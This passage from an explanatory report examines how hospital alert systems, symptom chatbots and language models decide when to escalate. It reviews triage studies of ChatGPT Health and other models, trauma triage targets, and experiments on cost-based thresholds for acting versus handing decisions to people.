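The tradeoff was a sensitivity of only about 25% in the trial run. Kaiser therefore kept all the usual ways for a nurse, patient or relative to call for help. It also spent two weeks phoning the alerts to a few senior doctors before anyone else saw them, so those doctors could learn what sort of patient the system flagged.

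The hospitals set the threshold at 8% because they had a fixed number of nurses, and extra alerts would have delayed visits to sicker patients. Kaiser could have lowered the threshold by hiring more nurses. If the hospitals had weighed only a nurse's time against a patient's life, they would probably have chosen a far lower one.

When Kaiser extended the system to its other 19 hospitals, it added another step to screen the alerts. The system now recalculated each patient's risk every hour and produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients, with a sensitivity of 49%. The alerts went to specially trained nurses working remotely instead of to ward staff. These nurses read the patient's chart first and, if they were concerned, contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examined the patient and called the doctor. The doctor could then start treatment, move the patient to intensive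 care or arrange a palliative-care consultation.

According to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by the US government's agency for healthcare quality, Kaiser gave each hospital the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses. At 40 hours a week each, that is one nurse on duty around the clock. These nurses had no regular patients and had three hours to act on an alert. Because the system gives up to 12 hours' warning, they could deal with a cardiac arrest first.

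*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of an alert system on deaths. The 19 hospitals switched the system on at different times between August 2016 and January 2019, so the researchers could compare patients who triggered an alert with similar patients whose hospital did not yet have the system. Across 43,949 hospital stays, 15.8% of patients with the system and 20.4% of those without it died within 30 days of reaching the alert threshold. After adjusting for age, severity of illness and the general trend over time, the researchers estimated that the risk of death was 16% lower with the system, or 3.8 percentage points. This amounts to about one fewer death for every 26 patients who triggered an alert. Patients who did not trigger an alert fared no worse, so the extra attention to the others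 does not seem to have harmed them.

Kaiser did not assign patients or most of the hospitals at random, and Escobar and colleagues could not find out what had made the difference. Patients' treatments and the frequency of their checks had not changed noticeably. Deaths may have fallen because the hospitals became more attentive in general while preparing for the system. A smaller randomised trial elsewhere gave clinicians automated alerts and found shorter hospital stays but no change in deaths. In another study, a hospital system automated the original NEWS score and sent alerts straight to the wards. Nurses largely ignored the alerts, and transfers to intensive care and deaths stayed the same.

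## Chatbots that advise how urgently to seek care

A hospital alarm goes to a nurse or doctor, who can examine the patient before anyone acts on it. A chatbot that answers questions about symptoms advises the patient directly. It escalates by telling the patient to see a doctor or go to an emergency department. If it underestimates the urgency (under-triage), it can delay treatment that would have saved a life. Overestimating the urgency (over-triage) wastes the patient's time and money and crowds emergency departments.

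### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days and published the results in Nature Medicine that February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

The study used 60 short case descriptions, or vignettes, based on 30 medical scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only the patient's symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood test results. The vignettes also varied by the patient's race and sex, whether someone had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. Running each vignette with all 16 combinations of these details produced 960 responses.

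For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already used clinical guidelines to decide which levels to accept. They accepted one level for the clear half of the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the borderline half. The table shows the results for the clear half.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
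| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of its 128 responses to people who could have stayed at home (64.8%), it told them to see a doctor, but it never sent them to an emergency department.

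Much of the over-triage came from uncertainty. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of these patients when the vignettes gave only symptoms, but 34.4% when they also gave test results. For one patient with a sore throat and a slight fever, 13 of 16 responses were too urgent when the vignette didn't include a test for strep, a bacterial infection that a doctor would treat. None were too urgent when it included a negative test.

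In most of the missed emergencies, ChatGPT Health misjudged how much a finding mattered. In one vignette, a man's asthma attack had not eased after four uses of his inhaler, and a blood test showed slightly raised carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health correctly explained that this was an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but then discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

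The chatbot also leaned towards waiting in borderline cases. When the physicians would have accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, it chose the later visit 72.7% of the time. Only 3 of the 480 borderline responses recommended less urgent care than the physicians would accept, so it rarely made an error by their standard. But if a missed emergency is much worse than a needless trip, a chatbot should lean towards the more urgent option when it is unsure.

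### Two illnesses behind the headline figure

The 51.6% comes from only four vignettes, each describing either the asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged responses, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 |

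Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Without the asthma responses, the under-triage rate would be 5 out of 32, or 16%. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health triaged them correctly in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would give an under-triage rate of 17%.

These percentages don't estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because each depends on which illnesses the researchers included. Sixteen versions of the same asthma attack show how reliably the chatbot handles that attack, but they are not 16 independent emergencies. The results do suggest where the chatbot has trouble. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB that the errors came in more complicated cases where time mattered (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). Someone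 having a stroke is already in obvious danger, whereas the man with asthma is in danger because of what may happen in the next few hours.

### Details that changed the response

Some patients in the vignettes mentioned another person's opinion, such as a friend who said it was nothing serious. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. Only 21 of these 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Some remarks were false alarms, although news reports emphasised relatives who played symptoms down. Nearly all the shifts that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The remarks had no significant effect on the clear cases. Neither did race, sex or obstacles to care, although the study was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

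More worryingly, a banner linking to a suicide and crisis line disappeared when one patient's message included normal laboratory results. The patient, a 27-year-old, reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. The tests, such as thyroid function and blood count, do not show whether someone is in danger of suicide. The written advice was equally urgent in both versions.

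Ramaswamy and colleagues then extended this test to 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in only four of them. Its appearance did not match the level of danger, since it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

Testers can learn a lot by changing one fact at a time, as with the paired loan agreements in the auditing example. Adding a normal thyroid test result to a message about suicide should not change how urgently the chatbot advises the person to seek care.

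### The same cases in four formats

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company said people are meant to use the product in a continuing conversation, with follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to pick one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first.

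In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such instructions matter. They had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The researchers began with 17 scenarios of their own, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models gave the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time under exam-style instructions and 70.1% of the time when they answered ordinary patient messages freely. The difference was far larger for an asthma attack, which the researchers ran 25 times in each format with the same medical content.

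| Model | Advised emergency care when it had to choose a letter | Advised emergency care in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

An early version of the paper stopped there and argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran a more careful replication and withdrew that general claim.

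The replication used the 60 original vignettes, each in its basic version, with a white male patient and no added remark or obstacle. Six models received each vignette either in its original wording or rewritten with the same facts as a message a patient might send. A second physician checked the rewritten messages, and the researchers replaced eight that changed the content or the apparent urgency. The models answered each wording by choosing a letter or in free text. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted each free-text answer into one of the four levels.

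| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points across formats, but the share of missed emergencies was three times as high with the worst format as with the best. This time free text did worse than letters.

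The main reason is that the scale has no level for "today". When asked about the ketoacidosis symptoms in a patient's own words, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up in the blood) now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. The two grading models, instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, often scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", one level too low. Every missed emergency in free text was of this kind. When the models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 responses.

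The graders also disagreed. Of the six free-text answers about the ketoacidosis symptoms in their original wording, one grader counted one as emergency advice and the other counted five.

A physician checked some of the more difficult answers. In 15 disputed cases, the physician's reading of the model's recommendation always matched at least one grader's. But the physician's own choice of care was within the original study's accepted range in only 6 of the 15. In particular, the physician did not think the asthma vignettes had to be emergencies. The original study's physicians had agreed closely, so one dissenting opinion does not overturn their emergency label. The dissent does matter for the headline figure, though, because 28 of the 33 misses depend on that label.

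The replication also has limits. The models produced a new answer in each format, so some of the difference may come from changes in the advice rather than in the scoring. Because the researchers ran only the basic version of each vignette, their 17% is not directly comparable with the original 51.6%. On the same four basic versions, ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency out of four. Even that result makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was, because the basic version of the symptoms-only asthma vignette was the only one of 16 versions that it got right.

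Other results from Fraile Navarro and colleagues support the original concern about context. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 versions of the ketoacidosis symptoms, with the exam-style instructions. It recommended emergency care in all eight versions that included no remark from another person, but in only one of the eight that included one. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16.

Together, the two papers show that ChatGPT Health handled one kind of asthma attack in a way most of the physicians involved considered unsafe. They do not support the claim that AI chatbots miss half of all emergencies.

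### Conditional advice

Doctors seldom decide how urgent a problem is from one message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the models' free-text answers made urgent care depend on information the model did not yet have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. On the emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 answers were conditional. A test that ends after one reply has to score that first reply as if it were the final advice.

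The same problem can affect any test of escalation. An invoice assistant might write, "Pay this, unless the supplier also overcharged us last month." A grader who can record only "flagged" or "not flagged" has to pick one, even though the clerk who reads the note may do the right thing. An assistant that has to answer yes or no may also use a different threshold than it would in a note. Testers should therefore run the same cases in more than one format and report how often the graders disagree.

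Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions and answering them from a fixed script. Such scripts could come in pairs, so that the patient with diabetes reports a high ketone reading in one and a normal reading in the other. The model should send the first patient to the emergency department and give the second less urgent advice. In a third script, the patient could say that there is no ketone meter in the house. A model that then keeps asking for a reading has failed, even if its first reply was sensible.

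*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) turns 500 medical cases into short sequences of messages in which the patient reveals more each time. At each stage, the right action is either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a routine visit or urgent care. The researchers told 11 models to be brief, safe and practical, then gave them some of these messages. When the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the answers did so clearly enough to count. Most of the other answers already made a recommendation.

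This seems to conflict with the finding that models often ask questions. One of the researchers' examples suggests why. A user writes only, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT tells the user to sit down and sip water, lists more than a dozen signs that call for an ambulance, and finally asks some questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues would count this as a conditional plan that includes a question. Hua and colleagues want one clear action, because a dizzy person may not read to the end.

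Conditional advice is useful if the conditions are few and the patient can check them, but with a dozen conditions, the patient has to do the triage. *CARE-Bench* uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to reduce each mixed answer to a single label. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases and their correct answers, with human review. The low score may therefore partly reflect how GPT-5.5 classifies mixed answers.

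### Later models

More recent tests have found fewer missed emergencies, though their cases and scales differ too much for a direct comparison with ChatGPT Health. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 psychiatric cases. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), the chatbots recommended less urgent care than was needed, always by one level. Of their 786 errors across all levels, 97% were recommendations for more urgent care than was needed. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting 20% of those right.

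These chatbots ranked the cases in roughly the right order of urgency, but set their cut-offs too low. When Weilnhammer and colleagues relabelled each chatbot's answers without changing that order, for instance by counting some "within a week" answers as "routine", accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. The corrections also worked on reworded messages about the same cases, but nobody has tried them on new cases. The chatbots' reported confidence would not have helped to find the errors, because it was high for all 23 missed emergencies.

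Free text made little difference in that study. The chatbots caught 94% of emergencies with the four levels and 96% when asked instead for one sentence of advice that included when to seek care. A single sentence that has to state a time leaves little room for a conditional plan. This suggests that free text causes problems mainly when the timing is left open.

Breathing problems are a closer match to the asthma vignettes. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about them for *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026). Their scale has five levels, including one for same-day care. When a chatbot gave conditional advice, reviewers scored the part that applied to the symptoms in the question and ignored advice about symptoms the patient had not mentioned.

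| Chatbot | Under-triage, all 150 questions | Under-triage, 50 emergencies | Over-triage, all questions | Same practical advice when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 5.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6.7% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 7.3% | 84.7% |

ChatGPT-5.5 had the lowest rate in every error column, so its fewer misses did not come with more false alarms. It missed 4 of 50 emergencies (8%), which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. The last column matters because a patient usually asks only once. Two of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 pairs of answers differed by at least two levels of urgency or switched between emergency care and routine or home care, compared with eight for Grok 4.1.

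Some of the same researchers found more misses in questions about depression in old age. *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT rated 5 of 30 high-risk cases as less urgent than they were, and Gemini 8 of 30. Older people may express suicidal thoughts indirectly, for example by giving away possessions, so the chatbot has to recognise the danger before it can judge how urgent it is.

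### Error limits set in advance

After a test, a developer can almost always find a reason to call the error rate acceptable, unless they decided beforehand what would count as failure. Researchers at Verily, a health technology company, set their failure criteria before testing the company's symptom assistant, which runs on a small OpenAI model. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*.

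The study used 772 invented cases. In each one, the assistant could question a simulated patient before giving advice. Five physicians judged each case without seeing that advice, and their most common answer became the reference standard. If there was a tie, the more urgent answer was used.

| Error | Limit | Result | 95% confidence interval | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case, advice not urgent enough | 5% | 6.9% (28 of 406) | 4.6% to 9.8% | No |
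| Non-urgent case told to rely on self-care | 15% | 18.4% (56 of 305) | 14.2% to 23.2% | No |
| Advice more urgent than necessary | 30% | 11.0% (40 of 364) | 8.0% to 14.7% | Yes |

To pass, the assistant needed the whole confidence interval for its miss rate to be below the 5% limit. With 406 urgent cases, it could miss no more than 11 (2.7%), because any more would have pushed the top of the interval above 5%.

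The assistant made the two more harmful errors too often, but its rate of over-triage, the least harmful error, was far below the limit. If the assistant ranks cases well by urgency, Verily could lower the threshold for urgent advice and accept more over-triage. The published results do not show how well it ranks cases, because it gives only a category.

Physicians disagreed about most of the urgent cases that the assistant missed. It missed 3 of the 312 urgent cases on which all the physicians agreed, and 25 of the other 94. The assistant would easily have passed a test that included only the clear cases, but people with ambiguous symptoms probably need advice most.

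### What the limits imply about costs

A developer who sets a lower limit on missed urgent cases than on over-triage is judging that a miss is worse. How much worse depends on the share of users who need urgent care. Suppose 1,000 people use a symptom assistant and 100 of them need urgent care. A 5% limit on misses allows 5 misses, and a 30% limit on over-triage allows 270 of the other 900 to get advice that is too urgent. If the developer considers these two totals equally bad, one miss is as bad as 54 needless escalations, and the assistant should escalate when the probability that a case is urgent is above about 2%.

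| People who need urgent care, per 1,000 | Misses allowed | Needless escalations allowed | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 150 | 6 |
| 100 | 5 | 270 | 54 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 297 | 594 |

More than half of Verily's test cases were urgent, so the same limits imply a cost ratio of only about 5 or 6 for those cases. They would imply a much higher ratio for the general public, where emergencies are rarer. A developer with a particular cost ratio in mind should therefore recalculate the limits for each group of users, or compare thresholds by net benefit, as hospitals can for their alarms.

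Separate limits on under-triage and over-triage have an advantage over a single accuracy score. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89%, but half of its 50 cases were emergencies, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. Under Verily's limits, that hypothetical chatbot would miss no emergencies but fail the over-triage limit, with a rate of 100%.

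A single limit can still combine errors with very different costs. In 23 of the 40 cases it over-triaged, the assistant told people who could have looked after themselves to arrange an ordinary appointment. In the other 17, it told people to seek immediate care, which costs far more.

### Targets for trauma teams

Verily took its 5% limit partly from trauma care, where hospitals have used such targets for years. A hospital can assemble its full trauma team before an ambulance arrives with a badly injured patient. According to Schellenberg, in *Trauma Team Activation*, the American College of Surgeons considers under-triage acceptable below 5% and suggests that over-triage is typically 25 to 35%. The college tolerates more over-triage because a severely injured patient who arrives without the team waiting is more likely to die. But one study put the cost of over-triage at more than $130 million,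 and if the team is called for too many patients, the hospital can no longer treat them all properly.

The 30% in Verily's limits may not measure the same thing as the similar trauma figure. Verily divides the over-triaged cases by all the cases that could have been over-triaged, whereas trauma centres usually divide needless call-outs by all call-outs. Suppose again that 100 patients out of 1,000 are severely injured and the hospital calls the team for 95 of them. If 30% of all call-outs are needless, that makes about 41 needless call-outs, whereas Verily's definition would allow 270. By the same reasoning as before, the implied cost ratio is about 8 instead of 54.

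The evidence for the 5% target is also thin. *The magic number* (Jammula, Bradburn and colleagues, 2018) notes that the college gives only a limited rationale for it. Hospitals have often missed the target by a wide margin. *Study: ACS' Recommendation for Trauma Patient Triage May Not Be Feasible* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a study of more than 93,000 patients who first went to hospitals without a trauma centre between 2001 and 2005. Under-triage was 69%, and over-triage was 53%, above the 50% the college then allowed.

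The reference standard is part of the problem. Trauma centres usually define a severe injury as a score of 16 or more on a scale that adds up damage to different parts of the body. A patient with a stab wound to a leg artery may score low but need surgery at once, while a patient with several moderate injuries from a car crash may score above 16 and not need the full team. At Schellenberg's hospital, 16% of severely injured patients were under-triaged by this definition, but only 14% of those needed an emergency procedure to stop bleeding or other emergency surgery, or died. They made up about 2% of all severely injured patients, so the hospital misses the target by the official definition but would meet it if only these patients counted as under-triaged.

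Patients are also less likely to act on a chatbot's advice than a trauma team is to respond to a call. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of tools that patients had actually used, covers one study in which 53% of the people whose symptoms the tool rated as an emergency did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. In another, 60% of those who got needlessly urgent advice said they intended to follow it. If many users ignore urgent advice, far more than 5% of people with emergencies will stay home even when the chatbot's advice meets a 5% limit.

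## An experiment on when models act and when they hand over a decision

When a chatbot tells someone with an asthma attack to wait a day, it may have misread the symptoms, or it may have read them correctly and accepted too much risk. Scoring only the final advice doesn't show which error it made. In March 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju published an experiment that separates the two errors. They told language models how likely a prediction was to be right, then recorded how often each model acted on it and how often it handed the decision to a person.

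### The threshold for a model's own predictions

Suppose a model processes loan applications by predicting what the bank's staff would decide, and each prediction is right with probability *p*. Escalating a case costs *c*, the time of the person who takes it over. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and *L* if it is wrong, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *L*. Escalating is cheaper when

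*c* < (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equally *p* < 1 − *c* / *L*.

This is the general cost rule applied to the chance of an error, 1 − *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that 1 − *c* / *L* is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost if the model's estimates of *p* are calibrated.

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the accuracy threshold for acting is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. At 80% accuracy, acting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 escalations, so the model should act. At 70% accuracy, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 escalations, so it should escalate. If an error is 20 times as bad as an escalation, the threshold rises to 95% and the model should escalate in both cases.

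A model that misjudges its own accuracy shifts the threshold at which it acts. If it overrates its accuracy by 10 points and applies the 75% threshold to its own estimates, it will act whenever its true accuracy is above 65%. A model that underrates itself by 10 points will escalate unless its true accuracy is at least 85%. The expected loss increases with the size of the bias in either direction.

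### How the experiment works

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The cases came from large collections of recorded human decisions. Models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve an application, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth collection, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a separate check.

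Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case, explained its reasoning in one sentence and made its prediction. In the second, it saw that prediction again and chose to implement it or escalate.

Most cases came with what the researchers call a signal, a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple statistical model on similar cases. For example, the signal might be that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, so a prediction of approval for such an applicant would have about a 91% chance of being right. The researchers used groups of cases with different accuracies so that they could plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy.

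The researchers summarised a model's behaviour by fitting a straight line to these points and finding the accuracy at which the line crosses an escalation rate of 50%. They call this accuracy the implicit threshold. A model with a threshold of 90% hands over most cases in which it is 80% likely to be right, while one with a threshold of 55% acts on most of them. The paper's introduction states the opposite relationship, but its formula and results clearly show that a higher threshold means more escalation.

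### Thresholds from 53% to above 100%

At this stage the prompts did not mention costs, so there was no correct threshold. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio at which each threshold would be correct, 1 / (1 − threshold).

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
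| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |

A company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano to save money would get a system that escalates more, as if errors were five times as bad. The larger Qwen model escalates more than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model escalates less, so size doesn't predict whether a model will escalate more or less.

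A threshold above 100% means the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even when the prediction is certain to be right. This can happen because a model is very cautious or responds little to the accuracy it is given. If a model escalated 70% of cases at 50% accuracy and 60% at 100% accuracy, its line would reach 50% only at an impossible accuracy of 150%. Several models' escalation rates also went up and down as accuracy rose, and a single threshold doesn't show this.

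*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) recovered a threshold in much the same way, but from the model's own confidence instead of a stated accuracy. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options when it had to answer. GPT-4o declined half the time at a confidence of about 77%. It declined gradually less often as its confidence rose, and by their fitted curve it would still decline about a quarter of the questions on which it was 97% confident. Their prompt told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry, so 77% is not its threshold in every setting.

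Kumaran and colleagues also altered confidence directly in another model, Gemma 3 27B. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished confident answers from unconfident ones, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence, and a quarter from changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence. This supports DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's description of the decision as an estimate followed by a threshold.

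### How accurate the models assumed they were

The researchers then removed the signal, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They matched its new escalation rate to the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate before. If a model escalated 30% of loan cases without a signal, and had also escalated 30% when told it was 90% accurate, they inferred that it estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

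By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case group, or 66%. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their average accuracies were all between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loans and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

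Overconfident models did not tend to have low thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy but still escalated most cases with a signal. Predicting how a model will behave therefore requires measuring both its confidence and its threshold.

The self-estimates assume that a model keeps the same threshold when the signal disappears, which the experiment did not test. A sentence stating that 20% of similar predictions are wrong might also remind the model that errors happen. If so, the model would escalate less without the sentence even if its estimate of its own accuracy were no higher, and the method would count it as overconfident.

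### When stating the costs helps

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that acting on a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. They also tested the models with longer reasoning. The table shows how often each model chose the action with the lower expected cost, which was to escalate when accuracy was below 75% and to act when it was above.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
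|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both reasoning and stated costs to improve. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less and so acted on too many doubtful ones. It hardly changed when it was told the costs but could not reason. GPT-5-mini improved by 11 points when told the costs, even at its lowest reasoning setting, so the claim in the paper's introduction that stating costs has no effect by itself is true only of Qwen. OpenAI does not let users turn GPT-5-mini's reasoning off completely, so the model may have reasoned just enough to use the costs. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 in the others, so small differences in the table mean little.

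Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment, but other researchers have tested whether models follow stated penalties when they have to estimate their own accuracy. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions and told them how much credit they would get for declining to answer. In one condition, the scoring was equivalent to 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −3 for a wrong answer. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and an error loses 4, so this is the 4-to-1 case again, with a threshold of 75%.

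The four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But Kalai and colleagues found that all four scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so each would have done better by declining every question. The models were too confident in their answers to decline often enough.

Ten models in another test barely responded to changes in the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. On a set of very hard questions, the models still answered almost everything, even when the prompt told them to base the decision on their confidence.

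These ten included GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick, which had escalated most cases in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment. Differences between the two tests could explain the reversal. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had the model make a prediction, then asked it in a separate turn whether to pass the case to a person. The exam test let the model leave a question blank. A model's implicit threshold therefore depends on the setting, and a company should measure it with the prompts and options it will use.

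*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by less than one point, when it should have raised it. Someone who saw only the 91% might conclude that the high threshold had made the models careful.

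Moon also ran a test similar to the one with the signal. He showed each model its own answer, the probability that it was correct and a threshold for answering. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained only the numbers. Some versions weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability. This suggests that the signal may not completely replace a model's own confidence either.

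### Training a model to calculate the cost

Because many decisions were still wrong with prompting alone, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on examples of good responses. Each example worked through the calculation in words. It subtracted the signal's accuracy from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied that by the cost ratio, and compared the result with 1, the cost of escalating. For a signal of 91% and a ratio of 20, the error rate is 9% and the expected cost of acting is 1.8 times the cost of escalating, so the model should escalate.

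The training cases covered hotels, loans and Wikipedia comments. The cost ratios were 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, and the costs were described in several ways. The researchers kept the film ratings out of training to test whether the method would also work on them.

The fine-tuned model made the right decision in every film case. Across the 12 combinations of four collections and three ways of describing the costs, it scored 100% in 11 and 98.3% in the other, which was hotel bookings with costs in dollars. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a case where acting and escalating cost the same, so neither choice was really a mistake.

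The model learned a procedure that works on a new subject. But the test used the same six cost ratios as the training, so it does not show what the model would do with a ratio of 5 or 30. The model would probably handle those ratios correctly because it writes out the multiplication, but nobody has reported testing this.

When the researchers removed the signal, accuracy fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still wrote out the calculation and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

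Even 84% overstates how well the model did. At a cost ratio of 2, the threshold is 50%, so almost any plausible accuracy leads to acting. At 20 or 50, the threshold is 95% or 98%, so almost any plausible accuracy leads to escalating. A model that assumed 80% accuracy for every case would get most of these decisions right without looking at the details. The accuracy estimate matters much more at a ratio of 4, where the threshold falls in the middle of the usual range. At that ratio, the fine-tuned model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

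### When the model has to supply the probability

In most real work, models aren't told how accurate they are on cases like the one in front of them, but they do have some information of their own about this. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that reasoning models declined questions they had previously got wrong more often than questions they had got right, in all 16 combinations of a model and a set of questions.

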